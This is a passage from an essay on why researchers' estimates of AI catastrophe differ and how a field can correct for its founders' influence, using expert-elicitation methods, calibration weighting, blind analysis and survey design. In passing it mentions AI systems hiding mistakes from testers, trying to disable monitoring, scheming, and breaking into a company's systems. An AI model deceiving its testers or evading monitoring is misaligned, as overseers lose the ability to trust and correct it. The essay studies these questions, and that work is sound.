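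A ratio of six isn't enormous, and the leaders may have evidence that strong. Some of them work at companies where they see unreleased models and unpublished failures. Others have spent years on methods for controlling AI and know how many of those methods have failed. Most AI researchers work on something else and may not have read about them.

But people with similar access to inside information also disagree. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent alongside higher ones from other people who have worked at leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 percent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The different deadlines and conditions account for some of this disagreement.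 Still, moving from 10 to 50 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, so differences among insiders may be as large as the gap that inside information is supposed to explain.

The adversarial collaboration is harder to explain by unequal evidence. After eight weeks of argument, the two sides' medians were 20 and 0.12 percent. Moving from the lower figure to the higher one would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200, so the worried side would have needed extraordinary evidence that it failed to pass on during those eight weeks.

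People can also see the same event and disagree about what it means. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of an AI disaster at 5 percent, and then an AI system hides a mistake from its testers. One researcher thinks this was 60 percent likely if AI is heading for disaster and 20 percent likely if it isn't, so her estimate should rise to about 14 percent. The other thinks AI systems learn to hide mistakes by imitating people, and that this one was 50 percent likely to do so either way, so his estimate should stay at 5 percent.

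Founders can affect a field most deeply by shaping how newcomers interpret evidence. A newcomer may never adopt a founder's risk estimate, and may revise her own only in response to events, but still interpret those events in a way she learned from him. Her estimate would then come from both evidence and influence, and no percentage split between the two would describe it properly.

### Tests that could separate the causes

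Better evidence would come from situations where the three explanations predict different things.

| Test | If selection explains the gap | If influence explains it | If evidence explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow people from before they join | they were already worried and change little | they move towards their new colleagues | they move along with outsiders who see the same evidence |
| Compare students whom chance gave different mentors | mentors make no difference | students move towards their own mentor | students move alike if they see the same evidence |
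| Track followers after a founder changes his mind | followers stay where they are | followers move more than similar strangers | everyone who learns his reasons moves |
| Question all groups again after public news | members stay put, but different people join | groups move when their leaders do | groups move in the same direction at about the same time |

Nobody seems to have followed people into AI safety from before they joined. The Harvard poll covered only a single evening. A training programme such as MATS could do much better by surveying its applicants, including those it narrowly rejected, when they apply and again a year later. Suppose both groups' average estimate of doom started at 20 percent, and a year later it was 32 percent among those admitted and 27 percent among those narrowly rejected. News and general reading would account for about 7 points of the admitted group's increase,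 and the programme for about 5. Some of those 5 points might come from research the participants learned about, and some from the opinions of people they met there.

Comparing the students of different mentors is a flawed way to measure influence, because students usually choose mentors whose views appeal to them. Economists avoid this problem by studying randomly formed groups, such as college roommates. If two mentors were each happy to take either of two applicants, a programme could assign them by coin toss. Manski's draft lists random assignment as one of three sources of evidence about social influence, along with people's stated reasons and their behaviour. Research on p(doom) has relied almost entirely on the last two. The main exception is Field's small experiment with randomly assigned reading.

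A founder's change of mind offers a natural experiment, much as the deaths of eminent life scientists did for Azoulay and colleagues. Hinton and Bengio both became alarmed in 2023, a year of rapid progress in AI. But in AI Impacts' survey, the median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent in both 2022 and October 2023. Many individual estimates may have changed without changing the median, and most respondents weren't close followers of either man. Still, if deference to famous scientists mainly determined these estimates, we would expect the median to have changed somewhat.

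Not everyone who worked close to Bengio followed him either. Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar are core members of Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. In 2023 they co-wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which argues against focusing on the possibility that a rogue superintelligence will kill everyone. They are only two people, though, and may have held their view long before Bengio changed his. A proper study would compare what his former students and co-authors said before and after he changed his mind with what similar researchers elsewhere said.

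Even then, a founder who changes his mind because of public evidence makes a poor test of influence, because his followers can see the same evidence. ChatGPT helped to alarm Bengio, for example, but other people could use it too. We would learn more from followers' reactions if a founder withdrew an argument because he had found a mistake in it, when there was no new public evidence.

The test based on news has come closest to being carried out. Between 2025 and 2026, experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both raised their forecasts, which suggests that both groups were responding to events, but those forecasts were about AI's importance rather than its danger. Alexander reports that in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, over half of 1,580 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The median in 2023 was 5 percent, but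 the wording of the question may account for the difference, because one version already had a median of 10 percent that year.

Anyone who repeats this test should compare changes in odds rather than in percentage points. Suppose everyone agrees that some piece of news is twice as likely if AI is heading for disaster as it is otherwise. Someone at 25 percent should then move to 40, someone at 5 percent to 9.5, and someone at 0.4 percent to 0.8. All three have doubled their odds in response to the news, but because their estimates rose by 15, 4.5 and 0.4 percentage points, the first person seems to have overreacted and the last seems to have barely reacted.

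### Mathematicians consider the danger

In the autumn of 2026, some people from outside AI safety began to examine its claims. On September 16, forty-two mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, acknowledged that many people dismiss warnings about AI as company hype, but replied that mathematicians "can see independently, and very clearly" that the speed of AI's development is very worrying.

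Part of that is right. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) quotes the letter, which describes how the best models went in three months from the level of a strong student to solving open research problems. Mathematicians are unusually good judges of this and didn't need anyone at an AI company to tell them. The organisers also guarded against one kind of bias. Terence Tao, who supports the letter and published Green's post on his blog, couldn't sign because he had collaborated with AI companies.

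But the signatories' views on what fast progress would lead to were much less independent. They wrote eight days after Coxon's resignation, when AI researchers' warnings of extinction were widely reported. Mathematicians' skill at judging proofs doesn't help them predict whether a machine that can prove theorems will escape human control. Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter, further encouraged by the 42 eminent names already on it. The letter is therefore good independent evidence that AI is improving very quickly, but weak independent evidence about p(doom).

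In October, Timothy Gowers and Sergiu Klainerman each published a long essay on the subject. Both had thought about it before, and they reached very different conclusions.

In January 2025, when Gowers was still a skeptic, he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks such arguments only begin the debate, because each has a well-known reply that skeptics need to answer. He ended up more worried than before but declined to argue for any particular position because he was "far too uncertain".

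By the time Gowers wrote the essay, he was on the advisory panel of Tsimerman's safety institute. He first planned to focus on a paper Tsimerman had co-written about ways AI might kill everyone, and later turned to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so his reading came largely from people worried about AI. But a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in 2025 hadn't persuaded him. Between that conversation and the essay, AI became far better at mathematics and broke into Hugging Face's systems. During the same period, Gowers joined the panel and met more mathematicians who were moving into AI safety. Evidence and influence both increased, and we can't separate their effects using his account.

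Gowers's earlier skepticism wasn't purely a response to evidence either. He admits that he avoided the subject because he was afraid of what he might have to do about it. He wondered how he could face his baby grandson if he came to believe in a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it.

Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, but gives no probability himself. He mainly disputes the claim that AI will improve itself faster and faster without human help. He accepts that programs can already improve parts of themselves, including the software they use to make further improvements, but says people still set their goals and decide how to measure success. He compares this partial self-improvement to attempts to create life in a laboratory, where after seventy years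 chemists can produce many of the components of a living cell but can't get them to work together and sustain themselves. He also doubts that a system built to optimise a given measure could invent something like calculus or evolutionary theory, since nobody could have written down the measure in advance.

This is a reasonable objection to a sudden intelligence explosion, though the analogy with cells is loose, because programmers can inspect and change every part of an AI system. It is a weaker argument that AI isn't dangerous. An AI that never has an original idea could still do great harm with known methods, and Klainerman himself says that failures of control matter even if the machine has no ambitions. Part of his case also depends on a philosophical belief that the mind explores a reality beyond the physical world, and someone who doesn't share that belief has less reason to accept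 the limits he claims machines have.

Klainerman had published essays on AI in January, August and September, so by October he was defending a position he had already taken in print. He also had something at stake, since he was arguing that his own profession has a future. His essay is still useful because readers can assess its argument about self-improvement without knowing anything about him.

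Both men are distinguished mathematicians, and both had watched AI solve problems their colleagues couldn't. In response, one came to doubt his old view while the other defended his. With only two people, we can't tell whether their philosophies, friends or temperaments explain why they reacted differently.

### Does it matter where a belief came from?

People on both sides try to discredit a view by explaining how others came to hold it. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Klainerman traces the warning to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who inspired the young Yudkowsky. Even if these histories were right, they might not give anyone a reason to lower their p(doom).

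Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant influences, and often illustrate it with an example from G. A. Cohen. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, and at Oxford he came to believe that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean. Students at Harvard, where W. V. Quine taught, mostly rejected this idea. Cohen thought he had good arguments for it, but he realised that he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard.

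Roger White (2010), in *You Just Believe That Because…*, argues that such discoveries are less damaging than they feel. Every belief has causes, and many good beliefs have accidental ones, such as picking up the right book. In his view, learning about a cause matters if it gives a person reason to think they judged the evidence badly. People in cases like Cohen's may instead be troubled that equally capable people disagree with them. Cohen could have learned of that disagreement by visiting Harvard, without thinking about his own history.

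In *Irrelevant Influences*, Katia Vavova (2018) proposes that people should become less confident to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means that the reason can't rely on the argument in dispute, since a person who found that argument convincing would find it convincing again. She doesn't require people to prove that they are reliable before they believe anything. Hardly anyone could do that without relying on the abilities in question, so the requirement would undermine almost every belief.

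Under this test, a safety researcher who discovers that her views go back to Yudkowsky hasn't yet learned that they are wrong. She has a reason for doubt if she also learns that he would have taught the same thing whatever the evidence was, that his other forecasts have often failed, or that equally careful people with different teachers reach a different answer. The last is true of almost everyone with an opinion about p(doom), so almost everyone should probably be somewhat less confident. This disagreement matters less for someone who can check each step of the argument than for someone who only adopted the conclusion.

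A field's history can also shape low estimates. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a New Scientist essay, an AI researcher recalls assuming that colleagues must have good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, the researcher concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". AI had gone through several rounds of hype that ended in disappointment. Students trained after such disappointments might well learn to find talk of human-level AI embarrassing, and might still feel that way after the technology had improved. By Vavova's standard, this history isn't enough to show that the unworried researchers are mistaken. Their record of underestimating AI progress is a better reason to think so, but only where their estimates assume slow progress.

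Incentives can also push estimates of doom either up or down. Alexander describes three versions of the charge against AI companies: that they talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to obtain regulations that only large companies can meet. But a company that wants to avoid regulation gains from a low p(doom), and so does a researcher who would rather not believe their life's work is dangerous. Klainerman draws on an attack on "AI alarmism" by Shyam Sankar, a senior executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to armies and hospitals. Neither Sankar's job nor Hubinger's at Anthropic makes him wrong.

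If a person decides that an influence was worthless, they should return to the estimate they would have had without it. Suppose two researchers would each have said 5 percent before they met their teachers. One learned from a worried founder and now says 25 percent, and the other learned from colleagues who had been through the hype and now says 1 percent. If both find that they picked up nothing but an attitude, they should both return to 5 percent, the first by lowering their estimate and the second by raising it.

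## How can a field check and correct for the influence of its founders?

Few people can work out what they would have believed without their teachers, but a field can collect and combine its members' estimates in ways that make influence easier to see. The easiest method adds a sentence to each estimate, and the hardest would change who gets paid to work on AI safety. Researchers have tested some of these methods on questions whose answers they later learned, such as how many starfish divers would find on a reef. Those tests are only indirect evidence that the methods would work on estimates of a catastrophe that has never happened.

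### Two numbers instead of one

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke suggested that people without their own view on when advanced AI will arrive should say whose view they are using. In one sample answer, a person has spent 30 minutes putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and gets a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether they accept all its assumptions. In another, a person defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. A listener who has already heard Cotra's forecast can then avoid counting it twice.

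The same habit would work for p(doom). Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have independent impressions of 10, 6 and 14 percent, and each gives 30 percent weight to a founder's estimate of 50 percent. Their adjusted estimates are 22, 19.2 and 24.8 percent. A reader who averages those three with the founder's estimate gets 29 percent. If all three also state their independent impressions, she can average those with the founder's estimate and get 20 percent, which counts the founder only once. She can then decide for herself whether to give the founder extra weight.

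Some forecasters already do something like this. One recently gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. This forecaster usually states numbers close to their own independent view, so that people don't end up deferring to one another in a chain. Adjusting for other people's opinions would make the forecast a little later and more spread out. But the forecaster finds it hard to separate the independent view from the adjusted one, because the independent view came partly from talking to many people.

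The main weakness of the method is that the two kinds of estimate may "bleed into each other over time", as a commenter on Clarke's post warned. Another commenter had spent a year asking people online whom they were deferring to, and often got no answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether reporting both estimates makes a group more accurate. But reporting both takes almost no effort, and an imperfect answer about deference is more useful than none.

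### Private estimates before discussion

In a Delphi study, experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion between the two rounds. Each person gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, organisers keep the scores anonymous in both rounds and don't seek consensus, because peer pressure could distort people's judgement. Under these rules, the organisers of the February 2026 summit would have collected everyone's risk estimates before recommending any memos.

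*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the procedure with predictions about the Great Barrier Reef. Seventy-six people, randomly assigned to eight groups, predicted 14 measurements that monitoring programmes would make within months, including water temperature and the density of coral-eating starfish. Thirteen of the measurements became available. Fifty-eight people completed both rounds. Of the 44 who changed at least one best guess after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall.

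Some of the largest improvements came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had entered 60 starfish, apparently thinking of the percentage of coral cover, and changed the answer to 0.6. A discussion about p(doom) could similarly reveal that two people who both say 30 percent disagree about whether a peaceful loss of human control counts as doom.

The benefit to the groups was less clear. When a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time. The study also had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so some people may have improved just by thinking again. The process took five weeks, although Hemming and colleagues thought a funded two-day workshop could replace most of it.

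*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts the IDEA protocol to AI risks and also lets experts keep their first estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the largest Delphi study of AI risk, 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, which may be the ones that worry them most, and the procedure doesn't correct for this selection. After seeing each other's answers and reasons, they still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophic outcomes, especially for dangers without precedent.

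The organisers also had a lot of influence over the results. After a pilot test, they raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. They acknowledged that small changes to such definitions could move a risk across the 10 percent line they used to report their findings. Anonymous rounds protect experts from each other's influence but not from the organisers' framing of the question. A private first estimate also can't remove what an expert has absorbed from a founder over the previous ten years.

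Organisers can at least check with little effort whether the wording matters. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models play both the experts and the mediator, so an organiser can repeat the exercise with one sentence changed. The models would be a poor source of independent opinions about p(doom), because their training text probably includes the founders' essays, and ten personas given to one model all rely on the same training.

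### Weighting experts by their record

A simple average treats all experts as equally reliable. The risk analyst Roger Cooke devised an alternative, the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). Experts answer these along with the questions of interest. For each seed question, they give three values that they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below, respectively.

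These three values create four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers. The analyst measures how far an expert is from this pattern with

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in interval k, and pₖ is the share that should have. The calibration score C is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a T at least this large through bad luck. The information score I rewards narrow ranges. It is the average, over all questions, of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), where rₖ is the fraction of the plausible range that interval k takes up. Then

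weight ∝ C × I,

except that anyone whose C is below a cutoff gets no weight at all.

Suppose two experts, Alma and Bruno, each answer 20 seed questions. For Alma, 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers fall in the four intervals, which is exactly the expected split, so her C is 1. For Bruno, the numbers are 3, 7, 7 and 3. Six answers fall outside his 90 percent ranges instead of the expected two, and his C is about 0.10. Even if Bruno's ranges are so narrow that his information score is twice Alma's, his poor calibration leaves him with about 17 percent of the weight, while she gets 83 percent.

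Experts are often poorly calibrated. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) examined 49 studies on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the 516 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, a level that a perfectly calibrated expert would fall below about one time in twenty.

In early tests of the model, analysts judged the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, an obvious flaw that *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes. Cooke and colleagues instead set the weights with about 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better overall than the simple average in 42 of the 49 studies. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, since the simple average had a slightly better mean calibration score, 0.54 against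 0.43. Cooke was assessing his own method, so an equally large test by someone with no stake in it would be more convincing.

Peer ratings and citation counts are poor substitutes for seed questions in identifying the best judges. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other reflected years of experience and publications, not accuracy. Weights based on citations also did badly. Among the reef forecasters, the most accurate people weren't the ones their peers had recommended. A field that trusts its founders because they are senior and widely cited may be relying on poor indicators of accuracy.

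### The trouble with seed questions about AI

Good seed questions come from the experts' own field and are close to the question of interest. General-knowledge questions don't work, because experts do no better on them than other people and the scores don't predict accuracy on questions in their field. For AI risk, an organiser could ask how often the next generation of models will try to disable monitoring in a standard test, or how many serious AI incidents companies will report next year. But accuracy on the existential risk tournament's short-range questions was almost unrelated to people's long-range risk estimates, so it's unclear whether any such question is close enough.

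An analyst also needs many seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Most studies have about ten seed questions.

Forecasters' errors on different questions also tend to be correlated. If AI improves faster than everyone expected, a forecaster can miss 20 benchmark questions for that one reason, and the model will count 20 separate failures. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimated that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three real studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping. If every pair has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand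 questions carry less information than 15 independent ones.

P(doom) doesn't fit the model well, because the model combines experts' ranges for measurable quantities and p(doom) is the probability of a single event. Colson and Cooke say expert judgement isn't appropriate where a field has no related measurements, and give the behaviour of a god as an example. They also cite a warning that nobody may be expert at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour, and how governments respond to AI is one of those outcomes. A cautious organiser could use the weights for parts of the forecast that researchers will soon be able to check, such as when AI will reach a certain ability, and use a simple average for the final step.

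### Hiding the result from the analyst

In a blind analysis, scientists work with altered data and don't learn their actual results until they have nearly finished (Stanford News, 2015). This might have helped the physicists who agreed too closely on the speed of light. The imaginary physicist in that example found one fault and stopped looking because her corrected result, 299,782 km per second, was close to the accepted value. If a computer had secretly added 31 to all her measurements, she couldn't have known how close she was and would have had no reason to stop there. If she had then found the other fault, which had subtracted 10, she would have published the correct value, 299,792.

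MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, want other sciences to adopt blind analysis. They argue that it also confronts researchers with unexpected patterns, which makes them examine their theories more critically. *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that blind analysis takes at least two people, because someone other than the analyst has to disguise the data.

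AI safety researchers could blind the experiments that people cite when they explain their estimates of p(doom), although p(doom) itself can't be measured. Someone judging whether a model was scheming could read its output without knowing which model produced it, or whether a tester had told it to reach its goal at all costs. If she saw scheming just as often in output from a model with no reason to scheme, her expectations would be a more likely explanation than actual scheming. Blinding would not help if she had already learned from a founder to count too many things as scheming.

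### Splitting the forecast

A person who adopts a founder's overall estimate may never have thought about the steps behind it. Asking people to estimate each step separately makes it harder to skip that thinking, and shows where they disagree. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to give their own probabilities for the six steps in Carlsmith's report. Their overall estimates ranged from far below 1 percent to over 75 percent, with Nate Soares at the high end. Estimating the steps separately did not produce agreement, but it let readers see which steps the reviewers disagreed about.

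The choice of steps can bias the answer. People hesitate to say that anything is nearly certain, so multiplying their probabilities for a long list of steps gives a small number. Someone who believes in an 80 percent chance of doom would have to put each of six steps towards doom at over 96 percent. An organiser could produce the opposite bias by listing six things that must all go right for humanity to survive. A cautious person who answers 80 percent every time would give a 26 percent chance of doom on the first list and a 74 percent chance on the second. Anyone who uses this method should ask for answers to both lists and treat a large gap as a sign that the person doesn't have a stable estimate.

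Splitting an estimate into steps works better when the steps are close to things people can measure. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would affect each part of an attack, given how well the AI did on particular test tasks. This is slow work. One model of a ransomware attack had ten factors and five levels of ability, so each expert had to make 50 best guesses, each with a range and a reason.

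### Counting lineages

A survey organiser can also group respondents by intellectual lineage, average the answers within each group, and then average across groups, much as some anthropologists count a cluster of related societies as one case. Suppose ten people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Six trained with the same founder and each say 40 percent, two university researchers each say 5 percent, and two forecasters who work together each say 1 percent. The average across all ten people is about 25 percent, while the average across the three groups is about 15 percent.

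| How the organiser counts | Average |
|---|---|
| Each person equally | 25.2% |
| Three lineages equally | 15.3% |
| Four lineages, with the founder's students divided into two schools | 21.5% |
| Four lineages, with the two forecasters counted separately | 11.8% |

The first two rows show how much a lineage can raise an average through size alone. The last two show that the organiser could nearly halve the result by choosing a different group to divide. An organiser with a strong opinion about AI could do this without noticing.

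Counting each lineage once also assumes that additional members contribute no new information, although six people with the same teacher will have had some different experiences. A compromise is to weight each group by its effective number of experts. If errors within each lineage have a correlation of 0.5 and the lineages are independent, the weighted average is about 17.5 percent. But nobody knows the correlation, and the founder's students may agree because they have studied the best evidence. The grouped average therefore helps test how much the result depends on one lineage, but it shouldn't automatically replace the ordinary average.

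### Changing who takes part

Averaging can't bring in people who never joined the field, so the remaining methods involve money and jobs, though there is little direct evidence for them. After eminent life scientists died, more outsiders tended to enter the subfields where the scientists' collaborators held less of the funding. This suggests that having several funders who choose their advisers separately would help. Two funders would help no more than one if both asked the same founder whom to support.

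Funders can also pay critics. A better version of the Future Fund's prize would let critics help choose the judges and would pay for a thorough review whatever its conclusion. Critics have a reason to exaggerate if they are paid only for changing the funder's mind, and to soften their criticism if they hope for more work.

Journals could make better use of outside referees. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes modeling review on the IDEA protocol, so that referees would judge a paper privately, discuss it, and then judge it again. Groups using this protocol have accurately predicted which research findings other scientists could reproduce. An AI safety journal could include a referee from psychology or statistics, and the private first round would keep that person from simply deferring to the specialists. The specialists would have to take time to explain the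 background, which is one reason researchers in a fast-moving field avoid outside review.

Training programmes could reserve some places for capable applicants who think the danger is small, or hide applicants' risk estimates from the people who choose among them. Each reserved place would go to someone who may leave for other work instead of to someone determined to stay. Skeptics may also not apply, or may change their minds after months among worried colleagues. A programme that surveyed skeptics at the start and end would at least learn something about how colleagues influence beliefs about risk.

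### Publishing disagreement

A field that advises governments has to decide whether to give them one answer. The IPCC has aimed for consensus since its first report in 1990. Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* sets out the case for this, which is that governments need a shared basis for negotiation, and that open disagreement can suggest experts haven't tried hard enough to agree or have let personal values affect their reasoning.

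The critics' favourite example is the sea-level projections in the IPCC's fourth assessment. At the time, research on how ice sheets might break up was new and uncertain. According to the climate scientist James Hansen, the need for agreement led the IPCC to discount this research, which made its projections too low. If he was right, the need for agreement made the experts sound less worried than the evidence justified. In a field whose founders are unusually worried, the same need could make experts sound more worried than the evidence justifies.

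The IPCC's rules allow formal minority reports on its summaries for policymakers, but Hulme notes that people rarely use them. He describes the argument that the IPCC should actively help dissenters write them, because courts and parliaments keep their authority without unanimity. Van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen (2010) complain in *Beyond consensus* that the summaries don't show where scientists disagree, so a politician would have to read the full assessment to find out.

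Van der Sluijs and colleagues acknowledge that openness has drawbacks too. Minority views can get so much attention that people forget what nearly everyone agrees on, and opponents of a policy can magnify every uncertainty. But the researchers argue that consensus didn't protect climate science from politics either. For years, Dutch ministers answered questions about uncertainty by pointing to the IPCC. Because the government had based so much on the science, opponents of climate policy had every reason to attack it.

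Hulme also quotes a test of when agreement is a sign of knowledge. The people who agree should share standards of evidence and come from diverse backgrounds, and different lines of evidence should point the same way. AI safety would have trouble passing any part of this test for p(doom). Worried and skeptical forecasters don't agree on how much weight to give theoretical arguments. Publishing a range of estimates, with a signed explanation from each camp, would describe the field better than a median.

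### An audit for survey organisers

An organiser with a few weeks and a couple of helpers could combine the cheaper methods.

1. Write a question with a definite outcome, deadline and condition. Have one person who thinks the danger is large and one who thinks it is small approve the wording, then give two versions to random halves of the sample.
2. Decide whom to invite before contacting anyone, and record which groups reply. Ask people who decline for a single number.
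3. Before sending any reading, ask each person privately for an independent impression, an adjusted estimate, the people they defer to, and roughly how much weight each of those people gets. Also ask what they would have said before they joined the field.
4. Ask for the probability of each step towards disaster and, separately, of each step towards safety.
5. Ask who taught and employed them, and what first persuaded them. Have two people with opposing views sort the respondents into lineages without consulting each other.
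6. Show respondents the anonymous answers and reasons, let them discuss what the question means and what evidence they have missed, and collect a second private estimate. Have a random third of them revise their answers without seeing or discussing anything, so that you can tell whether the discussion made a difference.
7. Have a helper shuffle the group labels while the analyst decides which answers to exclude and how to average them. Restore the labels only when those decisions are final.
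8. Publish the full spread of answers, every average and a statement from those in the minority. Repeat the survey with the same people a year later.

If the median adjusted estimate were 25 percent and the median independent impression 15 percent, the respondents would be attributing about 10 points to other people. If the two people in step 5 produced averages of 12 and 22 percent, the organiser should report both, since there is no settled way to combine the answers. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes mixed evidence even on the basic choice between averaging experts' individual values and averaging their whole probability distributions.

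At three hours each, 60 respondents would spend 180 hours on this, or about a month of one person's working time. Some will refuse to name the people they follow, particularly if one of those people might fund them, so somebody outside the field should keep the names. Even a perfect audit would show only where the estimates came from and how firmly people hold them, not which estimate was right.

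### Objections

Some people will object that these methods dilute real expertise. If a founder understands the danger better than anyone else, averaging her estimate with those of a dozen lineages that have barely thought about it will make the answer worse. Some evidence supports this objection. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were only luck by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. The real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

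So some experts are better than others, but fields seem bad at identifying them without a test, and nobody has a test for p(doom). It therefore makes sense to publish the founder's estimate beside the others, with her reasons, so that readers who find her convincing can give her more weight.

A more serious worry is that companies could use an audit to manufacture doubt. A firm that wanted to avoid regulation could quote the lowest average and leave out the rest. Publishing how many people hold each view, and why, won't prevent selective quotation but makes it easier to expose. Organisers should also state that a partly second-hand estimate isn't necessarily too high. But hiding disagreement is risky too, because a field caught doing it will find it harder to persuade people of anything else.

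Some of these methods also take a lot of time. Several forecasters now think AI could outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, and if they are right, five weeks of everyone's attention is a lot to ask. But people can say whom they defer to in a few seconds, and nobody has to stop other work while a survey runs. Colson and Cooke advise against elaborate studies when the answer would hardly affect the decision. Where worried people and skeptics would take the same precaution, they can take it now and argue about the risk estimate later. The more demanding methods make more sense for decisions that depend on the estimate, such as whether to halt a technology that could also save many lives.

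The hardest objection to answer is that an organiser's assumptions may simply replace the founder's. Someone has to choose the outcome, the seed questions, the steps and the lineages, and each choice can change the result as much as a founder could. It helps to have opponents design the study together, as in an adversarial collaboration, but they may share assumptions that neither notices. The AI Delphi study's organisers put all their data online, which lets critics redo the analysis. But to find out how much the question itself mattered, someone who expects a different answer would have to write a new question and put it to the same people.
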